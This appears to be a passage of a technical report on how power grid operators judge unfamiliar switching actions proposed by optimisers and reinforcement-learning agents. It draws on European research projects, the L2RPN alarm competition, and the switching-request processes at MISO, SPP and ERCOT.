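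ToOp searches with the simplified DC load-flow model, so it rechecks promising plans with the full AC model. It tends to skip a plan if a simpler one performs about as well. On the smaller grid, only 16.9 per cent of the candidates passed. Many failed because the AC calculation found no solution, which Westerbeck and colleagues suspect was often due to voltage collapse. Operators therefore have good reason to distrust a plan supported only by a DC calculation. The 133 plans that passed, all for a single moment of one day, are still far more than anyone could study in the time available.

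The table shows the best result for several kinds of plan. The overload is the sum of how far each line would exceed its limit after the failure that affects it most.

| Plan | Overload, larger grid | Overload, smaller grid |
|---|---|---|
| No switching | 1,269 MW | 2,637 MW |
| One split | No valid plan found | 2,171 MW |
| Two splits | 163 MW | 2,182 MW |
| Two disconnections | No valid plan found | 918 MW |
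| Two splits and two disconnections | 160 MW | 905 MW |

On the smaller grid, the two splits in the last row reduce the overload by a further 13 MW, which is barely more than a typical forecast error. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the plan without these splits. On the larger grid, two splits remove most of the overload, but no single split or disconnection was acceptable. Westerbeck and colleagues explain that two actions can help together even when each alone makes matters worse. This supports NESO's warning against carrying out only part of a plan.

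As of May 2026, operational planners at two European TSOs were evaluating ToOp. These planners prepare the grid for the next day and don't run it from a control room. Westerbeck and colleagues don't report which proposals the planners accepted. ToOp may later be used closer to real time. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, scheduled a demonstration for September 2026 in which engineers from 50Hertz and RTE would combine ToOp with a redispatch optimiser for real-time use.

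RL is still part of this work. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhüter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes GNN4GC, a project with three stages. The team first tests whether graph neural networks, which are suited to data in the form of connected points, can speed up load-flow calculations, and compares them with existing tools, including a solver by 50Hertz and TenneT. It then uses RL and other methods to select topologies, and finally tests the resulting agent on real grids. The long-term aim is a recommender for control rooms.

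Another German project tried RL alongside three kinds of optimisation from 2022 to 2025. The team held workshops with planners and control-room operators from all four German TSOs and tested the methods on historical data at Amprion, one of the four. Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *InnOpTEM* that several methods are suitable and that practical use depends on how fully a method covers the real constraints. So replacing an optimiser with an RL agent would not by itself make the proposals more usable for the TSOs.

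### Editing compared with a fixed list

Editing lets operators use knowledge that the model lacks and a fixed list can't take into account, such as that a crew is off sick or a switch has been sticking. But operators still need a way to check their edits. Lichtinghagen and colleagues say that operators would still have to check plans extensively, above all for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and shifts of power into lower-voltage grids. Gardner and colleagues' prototype helps with the last of these by showing the flows in the intact grid. It doesn't yet show short-circuit currents or the flows after the worst failure, so operators would have to check those elsewhere.

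Operators also have little time to edit a proposal. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, manual topology planning takes about 45 minutes in the German day-ahead process, and Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. If ToOp uses 15 of those minutes, operators have half an hour or less to choose a plan, edit it and do any further studies. Gardner and colleagues re-ran their optimiser at least three times for one twelve-hour plan, and they don't report how long this took in total. A shortlist like TenneT's needs much less work in the evening because operators have already reviewed its plans. An edited topology such as 48′ may never have existed before, so any short-circuit or stability study has to be done from the beginning.

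The bigger worry is that operators may edit every plan back to what they already do. An operator might forbid an untried split because nobody has studied it, re-run the optimiser, and forbid the next one for the same reason. Each refusal could be sensible, but after a few rounds the plan would contain only familiar actions. No published test has had operators edit real proposals, so none shows whether they would do this.

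Re-running the optimiser at least shows operators the effect of each refusal, which a fixed list does not. On ToOp's smaller grid, giving up both splits would add 13 MW of overload, and an operator could reasonably decide that the splits weren't worth the trouble. On the larger grid, refusing one of the two splits in the simplest plan would mean finding another combination or losing almost all of the benefit. An operator who sees that has a reason to ask for a study of the unfamiliar split instead of forbidding it again the next evening.

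The same approach would be harder with an RL agent. An operator could easily forbid an action, because the agent could take the next one in its ranking. But most agents choose one step at a time and can't guarantee that the rest of the plan is the best one available. Any estimate of how much a refusal worsens the plan would then include the agent's own mistakes, and a familiar action could look worse than it is because the agent made poor choices after it.

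## Justifying an unfamiliar action: alarms, simulation and explanation

Operators can't judge a switching action from experience if nobody in the control room has seen it before, so they need other evidence. An agent could raise an alarm when its confidence is low, a simulation could show what the action would do, or an explanation could show which factors led the agent to choose it. Simulation looks the most useful, because it tests the action regardless of what proposed it. However, the published work on all three consists of designs and computer experiments. No trial appears to have measured whether any of them makes operators more willing to carry out an unfamiliar topology action.

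### Alarms in the 2021 competition

In the 2021 L2RPN competition, agents had to raise an alarm when they were about to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. An agent may "surprise" operators with an action they would not normally take, and if the operators approve it and it works, they can add it to their own repertoire. Marot and colleagues argue that this depends on trust, and that operators will trust an agent more if it warns them when its confidence is low.

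The competition used a number called the attention budget in place of real operators. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to three. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. With each alarm, the agent also named one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem. An agent that survived the whole week received 100 points for alarms, and one that failed without a valid alarm received −200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the score was

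100 × (1 − ((35 − t)/25)²) × F,

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its reported scores match the squared version.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead earned 64 points with the right area and about 43 with the wrong one. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

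The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents had similar results:

| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |

Xd_silly uses a neural network to predict how actions would change the spare capacity on each line. It looks for sequences of up to four actions and simulates the most promising ones. It raises an alarm only if it finds no sequence that relieves the overload. SupremaciaChina relies more on rules, which check for overloads and disconnected lines and leave at least five time steps between alarms. A trained model also estimates how appropriate an alarm would be and can trigger one if the estimate is above 70 per cent.

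The alarms were much better at predicting when the grid would fail than where. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area, which is no better than guessing among the three areas. An operator would usually have had some time to react but would often have started looking in the wrong place.

Useful alarms are also harder to design for agents that act. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. For an agent that never acts, the rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. For an agent that searches for remedies, it gave them in only 10, because the agent often fixed the overload, so the alarm had wasted part of the alarm budget. When they added a check for what would happen if certain other lines failed, the numbers rose to 21 and 13.

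Later work has tried to learn the warning signs from data. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) uses about 40,000 failures of three agents on the 118-substation grid to train models that predict a failure 5, 15 or 25 minutes ahead. The models correctly predict whether failure is imminent in 87 per cent of cases. At that accuracy, most alarms in a control room could still be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. If failure were imminent in 10 of every 1,000 situations, and the models were 87 per cent accurate whether or not it was imminent, they would catch about 9 of the 10 failures but also raise about 129 false alarms.

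### Why an alarm can't justify a switching action

An alarm is an agent's prediction that it will fail, so it gives an operator little help in judging a particular split. An agent like Xd_silly raises an alarm only when it has found no good enough action. If it finds that splitting a substation in a new way would relieve an overload, it raises no alarm, and the operator receives an unfamiliar proposal without a warning. The split might still raise the short-circuit current beyond what the breakers can interrupt, but the agent has no basis for a warning because the simulator doesn't calculate that current.

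The outcome of a run is also weak evidence of whether any one action in it was good. An agent might make an excellent split at 9:00 and still fail at 9:30 because the simulated opponent disconnects another line, while a bad split on a quiet day might never cause a failure.

A confidence score for each proposal would be more relevant, but it could be high even for an action that is new to the operators, because the agent may have taken that action thousands of times in training. Experience in a simulator is no substitute for the control room's experience with the real grid.

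In one January scenario, the SupremaciaChina agent used up its alarm budget with an alarm 75 minutes before it failed, which was too early to count. It then made a long series of changes, apparently without a plan, that took the grid far from its reference topology. An operator would have received the agent's strangest proposals when it could no longer raise an alarm. A control room that limits alarms should therefore have a separate notice for unfamiliar actions that doesn't use up the alarm budget.

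### Testing the action in a simulator

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) of RTE, describes how operators mostly look for remedies by hand, guided by experience, and then validate their choice in a simulation tool. The paper proposes an assistant that would organise this work into tasks. Each task would contain the problem, such as an overloaded line, with its priority and the time left to solve it. It would also list the available actions and how effective each is likely to be. Operators could explore these actions interactively, so the assistant would not always have to explain itself.

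To justify an unfamiliar action, the assistant could first show the line flows before and after it, then the worst result after any single failure, and then the same figures for the operator's own plan. The table does this for the earlier two-line example, in which two generators send 200 MW to a city. The operator's plan is to reduce the generators' output to 160 MW and have a plant near the city produce the other 40 MW.

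| Plan | Highest line loading now | Highest line loading after losing a line | Supply to the city just after losing a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 125% | 167% | Complete, until the other line overheats |
| Operator's redispatch | 100% | 133% | Complete, until the other line overheats |
| Agent's bus split | 83% | 83% | 100 MW short |

If the display showed only line loadings, the split would look better in every respect, because its drawback, the stranded generator, appears only in the last column. An operator might remember the drawback of a familiar split without help, but a display for unfamiliar actions needs to include lost supply and any element that a failure would disconnect.

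The comparison with redispatch also helps the operator decide whether the split is worth the trouble. Redispatch still leaves the loading after a failure at 133 per cent, so the operator has a reason to look for something better, even if that turns out not to be the split. If redispatch had brought the loading down to 95 per cent, the operator could reasonably have kept to it and paid the cost.

Marot, Rozier and colleagues give an example of how timing complicates such decisions. At 7:00, forecasts show two possible incidents. One could happen in area 2 at about 8:30, and only one preventive action is available, which the operator can take only within the next few minutes. The other could happen in area 1 at about 9:00, and three actions would still work afterwards. By 8:00, a new forecast may show that the problem in area 1 has disappeared. The preventive action in area 2 might also make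 area 1 less secure.

If that single preventive action were an unfamiliar split, the operator would have no time to study it. The assistant would need to have simulated areas 1 and 2 together before raising the issue, because the split's effects on both areas matter. Otherwise, the operator would be right to refuse.

The forecast used in the simulation may also be wrong. In Koster and colleagues' design for TenneT, the operator asks the tool to test the plans it found for one weather forecast under a different one. The tool later alerts the operator if the chosen plan becomes less effective.

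Operators find simulated evidence more convincing when they can check it against what happened. Marot, Rozier and colleagues write that control rooms monitor the consequences of their actions poorly, so operators lack feedback. Their assistant would report in detail how the grid developed after each action. Suppose the simulation predicted that a new split would load a line to 88 per cent, and the line reached 90 per cent. After ten reports on this split, the next operator could consult its record, including any badly wrong predictions.

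A simulation can only test what its model contains. If a facility produces 70 MW after declaring zero output, as in the event Koster observed at TenneT, the agent and the operator's simulator may both use the same wrong figure, and the simulation may then fail to expose a bad plan. A load-flow calculation also doesn't replace the short-circuit and stability studies that a new configuration needs.

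### Explaining the choice of one bus split

Simulation doesn't show why the agent chose a particular split, or when it would have chosen differently. One way to find out is to train a simpler model to imitate the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 219 possible actions. They trained an agent with PPO, then trained a decision tree on the choices it made when some line was above 85 per cent of its limit. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. This one has at most 18 questions on any path and 100 possible endings.

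The agent's most frequent choice was action 147, which reassigns the elements of substation 8 to its busbars. If everything there was on one busbar before, this splits the substation. For a typical stressed state, the tree reaches this action as follows:

1. It checks which busbar element 8 is connected to. (Elements and substations have separate numbers, so element 8 isn't necessarily at substation 8.)
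2. It asks further questions, which near the top of the tree are mainly about the busbar positions of other elements.
3. It recommends action 147. The largest branch in the published diagram leads to this action and covers 89.6 per cent of the samples.

An operator could check each answer against the current topology in seconds. But the explanation amounts to "these elements are on these busbars, so reconfigure substation 8". It doesn't identify the overloaded line, the expected relief or the worst failure afterwards. Because almost nine tenths of the samples fall in one branch, it also does little to distinguish one stressed state from another.

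That branch also simplifies what the agent did. In the collected data, the agent chose action 147 about 2,700 times and the next most common action about 1,540 times. Action 147 therefore accounts for at most 64 per cent of the samples, so the branch must contain many cases where the agent chose another action. Questions further down the tree may separate some of these cases.

The tree recommended the agent's highest-rated action in 78.3 per cent of test states. Even when the two agree, they may base the choice on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled the inputs in turn to see which affected the choice most, and found that the agent relied mainly on line loadings while the tree relied mainly on busbar positions. An operator who asked why the agent proposed splitting substation 8 would get an explanation of the tree's choice, which may have little to do with how the agent made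 its own.

The tree may be more useful as a replacement for the agent, since its questions would then actually determine each proposal. In 100 simulated three-week periods, the tree kept the grid running to the end 59 times, compared with 37 for the agent and 3 when nobody acted. The tree may have done better partly because it always takes its preferred action, while the half-trained agent chose partly at random. These results come from one small grid without an opponent, and in one scenario the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds also warn that rules based on topology may work poorly when the same topology occurs with different flows.

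They suggest that operators may find the tree easier to check than the agent, because operators also think about switching in terms of busbars. That is plausible, but they report no test with operators.

A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the agent to make another choice, might be more helpful. In the two-line example, line 1 carries three quarters of the generators' output while the coupler is closed. If the agent acts once a line reaches 95 per cent of its limit, a counterfactual could be "With less than 152 MW of generation, the coupler would have stayed closed." An operator could verify this with a short calculation and would also learn when the split might no longer be necessary, but the explanation would still not reveal the stranded generator.

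In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini plan to develop counterfactual explanations for agents of this kind. They illustrate a bus split with a diagram, but their experiments adjust generators on a grid with six substations, and they don't apply an explanation method to either. They also cite a survey that found existing counterfactual methods for RL to be limited.

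### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

The largest European effort to combine these kinds of support is AI4REALNET, a research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million from the European Union and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the project's papers, states that RL's main advantage is its ability to find cheap actions that dispatchers are "unaware of or unaccustomed to".

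In 2026 the project's grid software became AINETUS, an open-source assistant hosted by LF Energy. In the slides *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Ricardo Bessa, describes RL agents trained in Grid2Op that produce recommendations, a fast neural-network solver that estimates line flows, and an interface called InteractiveAI that shows the recommendations to the operator. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* traces InteractiveAI to an earlier project on assistants for operators.

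The interface shows a live view of the grid, a timeline of past events, notifications about risks, and suggestions that the operator can adopt. According to LF Energy's *AINETUS* page, the software also shows operators why it recommends an action and how uncertain that recommendation is. The page doesn't specify what an explanation of a bus split would contain, or whether operators would also see the worst single failure.

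In *Building smarter grids with AI*, Bessa (2025) presents the prediction of agent failures under the heading of explainability. Such a prediction helps operators decide when to take over from an agent, but it doesn't show them why the agent proposes splitting one substation and not its neighbour.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, also from AI4REALNET, addresses unfamiliar actions more directly. It suggests alerting operators when a tool recommends a remedial action they haven't seen before, and asking them whether it fits what they know about the grid. This would at least prevent an operator from mistaking a new split for a nearly identical familiar one. The software would need a record of which actions each operator has seen.

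Under the framework, the operator's choices and comments should also pass through the interface to a function that learns from them, and the agent should take them into account in later recommendations. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, covers the project's work up to September 2025 and lists inverse reinforcement learning as one of the methods. This method infers a person's objectives from their choices. If operators repeatedly chose a plan with one open coupler and 95 per cent loading over one with three open couplers and 88 per cent loading, it could infer that they will accept at least seven percentage points of extra loading to avoid two open couplers.

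This kind of learning could easily make an agent stop proposing unfamiliar actions. If operators refuse a new split five times because nobody has studied its short-circuit current, the agent may learn that they dislike the split and stop proposing it, even after an engineer has completed the study. To avoid this, operators should be able to attach a reason to a refusal, and the reason should lapse when circumstances change. Marot, Rozier and colleagues propose a simple version of this, in which the assistant remembers, for a period the operator specifies, that a line is under maintenance.

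According to CORDIS, the project's plan for testing these ideas includes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and protocols for assessing operators' trust, workload and experience through InteractiveAI. Bessa's slides give April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the components on a virtual machine at RTE, with further software releases in September 2026 and March 2027.

The project's public reports and publications listed on CORDIS as of May 2026 include no trial of whether operators accept unfamiliar topology actions. The closest item is the user study of GridOptions, which is an optimisation tool rather than an RL agent. The project may still publish an acceptance trial before it ends in March 2027, but its existing measures of trust and workload would not be enough. The researchers would also need to record which proposed actions were new to each operator and which of those the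 operator accepted.

### Good explanations for bad actions

Better explanations could also lead operators to accept actions they should refuse. Marot, Rozier and colleagues warn that a system with "persuasive recommendations" could make control-room staff rely on it too heavily and gradually lose their expertise. Unfamiliar actions increase this risk because operators have less knowledge of their own to check a convincing argument against.

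The argument can be misleading even if everything in it is true. In the two-line example, "Opening the coupler reduces the loading on line 1 from 125 to 83 per cent" is a correct and attractive reason for the split, but it leaves out the stranded generator.

Language models make it easy to produce fluent explanations. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) recommends having a model explain why it chose a new grid configuration, "boosting operator confidence and understanding". But more confidence helps only if the configuration is sound. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimiser plans the order in which to restore grid sensors after a disaster, and a language model then writes the rationale. Basing the text on the optimiser's output helps keep it accurate. But if incomplete data had led the optimiser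 to a worse plan, the model could have written an equally fluent rationale for it.

One reply is to require every explanation to come with an action that software can test. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a language-model agent for repairing grid problems. The agent must return a precisely specified action with its rationale, not just advice in prose. The system checks that the action is valid, applies it to a simulated grid and calculates the resulting flows, which don't depend on how good the rationale is. But the split in the two-line example would pass a single load-flow calculation, since both lines are within their limits, so the test also has to include failures and lost supply.

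Another approach is to give operators evidence for and against several options. According to the AI4REALNET framework, GridOptions takes this approach, which reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. That claim seems sensible, because a drawback is easier to notice when another plan doesn't have it. But the tool's user study didn't test the claim, because it included no poor solutions.

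It may also help if operators write down their own plan before they see the agent's. They then have something to compare it with and get regular practice at solving the problem themselves. Marot, Rozier and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving for the same reason. Operators may not have time to write a plan first in an emergency, but they usually do when planning a day ahead.

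None of these safeguards has been tested on unfamiliar switching actions. A test would need to include faulty proposals on purpose, because researchers who measured only acceptance could count an increase in mistakes as a success. Suppose they gave operators 40 unfamiliar proposals in a training simulator, 30 of them sound and 10 with a hidden fault. Without explanations, the operators might accept 15 of the sound proposals and one of the faulty ones. With explanations, they might accept 27 and seven. Acceptance would have more than doubled, from 16 to 34, but a third of the additional acceptances would be mistakes.

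## Switching proposals from outside the control room in United States power markets

In parts of the United States, companies that buy or sell power can propose switching actions to the organisation that runs the regional grid. Engineers there study each proposal for weeks or months, so most of the decision is made long before an operator switches anything. The documented proposals came from optimisation software or market participants, not from RL agents. Many were used on the real grid, and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, credits them with $113 million in savings in 2025. It is much less clear whether the actions were new to the operators who carried them out.

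MISO and its neighbour, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), each run a power market and oversee reliability across many states. Local companies own the lines and employ the people who switch them. SPP's documents call such a company a "transmission operator", which is easy to confuse with a control-room operator.

### How a proposal passes through MISO

In June 2023, MISO announced a process for market participants to request switching to reduce congestion. It was the first regional organisation to allow such requests, according to Renewable Energy World's *Miso's Grid Optimization Process Could Be Improved With Get Software* (2023). Before then, staff found such changes from experience and used them occasionally, mostly for reliability, according to The Brattle Group's *Congestion Mitigation with Topology Optimization Case Studies and a Path Toward Implementation* (2021).

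The consultancy Strategic Partnerships describes most of the steps, and EPRI's *Transmission Topology Optimization* adds the last:

1. A market participant, sometimes working with a software vendor, submits a specific switching action to relieve a costly constraint. MISO's own analysts can also start a request.
2. MISO and the company that owns the affected lines study the effect on reliability.
3. MISO then studies the market, to check that the action would lower total costs and not just move the congestion elsewhere.
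4. An approved action becomes an operating guide, which tells operators what to open, when to do it and when to restore the normal arrangement.
5. On the day, the action goes ahead only if conditions on the grid make it safe.

The market study matters because the companies making requests have money at stake. The owner of a wind farm whose output is limited by a congested line would gain from almost any action that relieved the congestion, including one that raised costs for everyone else.

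Market participants submitted 21 switching requests to MISO in 2024. *Topology Optimization for Reliable and Efficient Congestion Management* (2025), a presentation by Pablo Ruiz and Alexandra Miller of the wind and solar developer EDF Renewables, reports that MISO approved six and put two more into use for reliability. Strategic Partnerships counts five implemented requests. Both counts could be right if one of the approved actions was never needed. Neither source explains why the other requests failed, so the low approval rate is weak evidence about attitudes to new switching. Some actions may have been unsafe or saved too little, and others may have become pointless when a planned outage was cancelled.

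Both sources put the 2024 savings at $21 million, about 1.2 per cent of MISO's $1.73 billion in congestion costs that year. In 2025 MISO approved eight actions and reported savings of $113 million, which would average about $14 million per approved action, so a few well-chosen changes can save a lot of money.

Press reports that MISO had saved nearly $100 million in 2026 are based on a MISO staff presentation. Utility Dive puts the savings at $95 million for the year so far, citing a presentation to MISO's Reliability Subcommittee on 18 August. The figure is MISO's own estimate and depends on what congestion would have cost without the switching. It also doesn't measure how much new switching operators accepted, because one familiar action used for months could account for most of the savings.

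### Opening a transformer in February 2025

Miller's slides include one case from MISO's real grid. At 16:10 on 26 February 2025, congestion was high and wind farms had to cut their output. NewGrid, the software vendor Ruiz heads, had developed a remedy, which was to open a transformer connecting the 345 kV and 161 kV grids. This rerouted about 10 per cent of the flow around the congested element. By 16:15 the congestion and wind curtailment had ended, and the element stayed uncongested for the rest of the day.

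Shifting 10 per cent of the flow off a congested line can release a lot of wind power. Suppose a line has a limit of 500 MW and the market operator is curtailing wind farms to keep the flow at that limit. Rerouting a tenth of the flow frees 50 MW of capacity on the line. If a fifth of any additional wind output flows over that line, the wind farms can produce another 250 MW before it is full again.

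The five minutes between the two readings don't show how long anyone had to consider the action. If it went through MISO's usual process, engineers had already studied it and operators had a guide that covered it. The slides don't report the date of the request, the results of the studies, or whether operators had opened that transformer before for another reason. They also come from a company that campaigns for such processes, so they probably show one of the better cases.

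An earlier example comes from SPP, which adopted a switching solution from outside its control room years before it had a formal process for such requests. In a study with SPP and NewGrid, The Brattle Group (2018) used software to search for switching actions that would relieve constraints on SPP's grid. SPP wrote one of the results, a remedy for overloads around Tupelo in Oklahoma, into an operating guide.

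### SPP's plan and the regulator's approval

SPP runs the grid in all or part of 17 states between northern Texas and North Dakota. On 21 May 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, to approve a process similar to MISO's. FERC approved it on 19 August, with a start date of 1 October.

SPP's *Economic Topology Optimization Process* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Two SPP working groups approved it eight months before the filing, so some of the numbers may have changed since.

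A request must identify the congested element or planned outage behind the problem, the equipment to switch, and how long the change should last. Applicants can also submit their own analysis, including any load or generation the action would leave connected through a single path. The main drawback of the split in the two-line example is that it would leave both generators connected this way, and an applicant who filled in that part of the form accurately would disclose it.

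SPP then simulates at least three scenarios or days, with and without the action. In each one, the action must cut production costs by at least $500,000, or by at least $100,000 if the saving is at least 5 per cent of the total. A saving of $120,000 would pass on a day that costs $2 million, at 6 per cent, but fail on a $4 million day, at 3 per cent. An action that saves enough on one day but not on another fails, which screens out proposals tuned to a single forecast. But SPP chooses the days to match the conditions in the request, so an action useful only during a rare outage can still qualify.

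An action that also passes SPP's reliability study goes to the local transmission company. The company checks for violations of operating limits and may also apply "subjective criteria" to cover unforeseen reliability concerns. These criteria are broad enough that a company could reject an action because its operators had never tried it, and SPP's document doesn't require a published reason. Strategic Partnerships reports that the approved plan keeps the local company's right to reject a proposal over reliability concerns.

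The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, plans to start a similar process in early 2027. According to Miller, its rules allow larger changes and require more explanation.

| | SPP (2025 document) | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a change | Usually one substation, or equipment on one line or transformer | Circuit breakers at up to three substations |
| Saving required | $500,000 in each case studied, or $100,000 if at least 5% | More than $1 million compared with redispatch alone |
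| Limits on numbers | One request per participant and six studies in total each month; usually three changes active at once | ERCOT may set a limit |
| Public comment | None specified | Normally 30 days |
| Explanation of the decision | None specified | Published within five business days |
| Later review | As conditions change | Every year, or when conditions require |

ERCOT also rules out any change that would leave customers on a single path, create new instability or cause a new overload. An approved change can be suspended if it threatens reliability or interferes with maintenance.

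### Support, and the concerns behind the conditions

Utility Dive and Strategic Partnerships mention no protest against SPP's plan at FERC. Its supporters included two industry groups, along with Evergy, a utility with its own transmission lines, and the energy companies Enel and EDF. The three companies argued in a joint filing that SPP already switched lines for reliability, that congestion was costing $1.6 billion a year, and that the region had curtailed an average of 1,382 MW of wind and solar power in 2025.

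The plan's conditions still address several concerns that line owners or market participants might have raised:

- Engineers could drown in requests, so SPP limits how many it accepts and studies.
- A change in topology could upset the market for transmission congestion rights, contracts that pay their holders when a particular path is congested. SPP therefore studies the effect on that market as well.
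- The local company would have to deal with a failure on its own grid while most of the savings went elsewhere. Its right to refuse gives it some protection, though it also lets the company block an action that would benefit the region.

The Brattle Group estimated that SPP could save $18 million to $44 million a year by optimising topology in its real-time market. In a statement supporting the decision, FERC (2026) commissioner David Rosner overstated this evidence by writing that SPP's 2018 pilot had "resulted in" those savings. The new process is far slower and allows only a few changes at once, so it could save much less. MISO's results suggest that it could also save more if a few constraints cause much of the cost.

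The limit on the size of a request may be a bigger problem. Ruiz and Caspary (2019) re-examined the evening of 10 March 2018, when three elements of SPP's grid were congested, one was overloaded, and wind farms were curtailing 285 MW. The software found three switching actions, one for each constraint, that together would have removed the overload and all the curtailment. Under the 2025 document, these would normally be three separate requests, which a single participant would need three months to submit. Once approved, they would fill all three of the usual places for active changes. Studying the actions one at a time could also miss their combined effect.

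### What approval makes familiar

Approval helps most when an action is new to the grid or outside written procedure. The studies give engineers evidence that the new configuration is safe, and the operating guide permits operators to use it. An operator who opens a transformer under an approved guide does not have to defend the action as a personal departure from normal practice. Operators who have never carried out the action still lack experience, but they now have instructions and colleagues who know about it.

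In American markets, operators were sometimes familiar with a switching action but not with the reason for using it. ERCOT's old rules prohibited switching to manage congestion whenever redispatch could solve the problem, however expensive the redispatch was. An operator might have known which line to open but had no authority to open it. Changing the rule would grant that authority without making anyone more open to new actions. MISO's savings are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar switching than they first appear, since some of the approved actions may be old reliability measures that MISO now also uses to save money.

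Ruiz argues that a switching action should be treated like a planned outage that can be reversed. MISO processes more than 15,000 outage requests a year, or about 40 a day, so its operators are used to running the grid with something out of service. Under SPP's process, the local company schedules an approved switching action as an outage. Operators, software and safety checks can then handle the new action the same way they handle outages every day.

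The comparison with maintenance outages works well for opening a line, a transformer or a coupler. It works less well for moving several lines between busbars, and it fails for closing a normally open coupler, which can raise short-circuit currents. Planners also try to schedule maintenance when the grid is lightly loaded, whereas switching to relieve congestion happens when it is heavily loaded. Operators who have taken a line out every spring may therefore know little about how the grid behaves without it on a windy winter evening.

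Some useful actions would look wrong even to an experienced operator. Ruiz describes changes that leave the flows unchanged but alter what happens after a failure. In a substation whose breakers form a ring, for example, an operator can open one breaker so that the loss of a certain line also disconnects a generator. Stranding a generator was a drawback of the split in the two-line example, but here it is the purpose, because losing the generator keeps the remaining lines within their limits. An operator who first saw this proposal during a shift would have good reason to suspect a mistake. A study could establish in advance whether the grid had enough reserve to replace the generator, and the guide could explain why the breaker should be open.

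None of these sources measures what operators think of the approved actions or how often they decide against one when conditions call for it. MISO could learn a lot by recording, for each guide, whether operators had used the action before, how often its conditions arose, and how often they carried it out. If conditions called for an approved action 50 times and operators used it 45 times, approval would probably have settled most of their doubts. If they used it only ten times, they would have remained unpersuaded despite having permission.

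### Proposals made minutes before an overload

These processes are far too slow for an action that an agent first proposes when a line is about to overload. ERCOT has five business days to post a proposal, normally allows 30 days for comments, and then has 15 days to decide. The total is about seven weeks, whereas the competition agents choose an action every five minutes.

The organisation could instead approve actions in advance and let an agent choose among them. A guide might permit operators to open a certain transformer whenever a particular line is out and another is above 95 per cent of its limit. The agent would watch for those conditions, check the action against the current state of the grid and propose it in time. The operator would then decide whether current conditions match the guide, which is much easier than deciding whether the action is safe at all. TenneT's shortlist relied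 on the same idea, as operators reviewed it before using it.

But approval at SPP's pace would produce a very short list. At six studies a month, SPP would need nearly three years to get through the 208 actions on Binbinchen's list, even if it never had to repeat a study. An agent limited to three active changes would have few options. The approach therefore suits a few valuable actions for recurring problems, and it would miss most of the unusual combinations that make RL agents interesting.

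For an action that nobody has approved, the studies would have to be done in minutes. According to Ruiz, NewGrid's software can find an action and test it against a specified list of failures in seconds to minutes, and could be used to advise operators in real time. This testing covers only part of the reliability study and doesn't replace the local company's judgement.

Ruiz also warns against analysing such actions too much, because they are reversible and waiting is expensive. That argument is fair for a day-ahead plan to open one transformer that operators can easily close again, but much weaker in an emergency. A large voltage angle can prevent a coupler from closing again, and customers may lose power before anyone can reverse a mistake. In that situation, an operator is probably right to choose an approved action over a slightly better one that nobody has studied.

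## Experiments on other experts given unfamiliar solutions

Experts in other fields both resist solutions unlike their own and learn from them. In simulations, air traffic controllers accepted their own earlier solutions more often than a colleague's, but still rejected a quarter of their own. Most of the advice they received was a recorded human solution presented as automation. Professional Go players began to make better and more original moves after programs surpassed all human players. The Go and chess programs learned by playing against themselves, much as an RL agent for the grid learns in a simulator. None of these studies involved grid operators, so their relevance depends on how similar the experts' work is to grid operation.

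### Controllers shown their own solutions

When two aircraft are on course to come closer than the minimum allowed distance, an air traffic controller changes the heading, speed or altitude of at least one of them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment, conducted with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, that tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own way of doing this. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Three were trainees, and the group averaged only 2.5 years of experience.

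The experiment took four weeks:

1. In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Each of four basic scenarios came in four rotated versions with renamed exit points, which made it hard to recognise.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the last week, the same controllers met the same conflicts again, with advice that they believed came from automation. Half of it replayed the controller's own solution. The other half replayed a colleague's, which was workable but changed a different aircraft, or changed the aircraft in a different way. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

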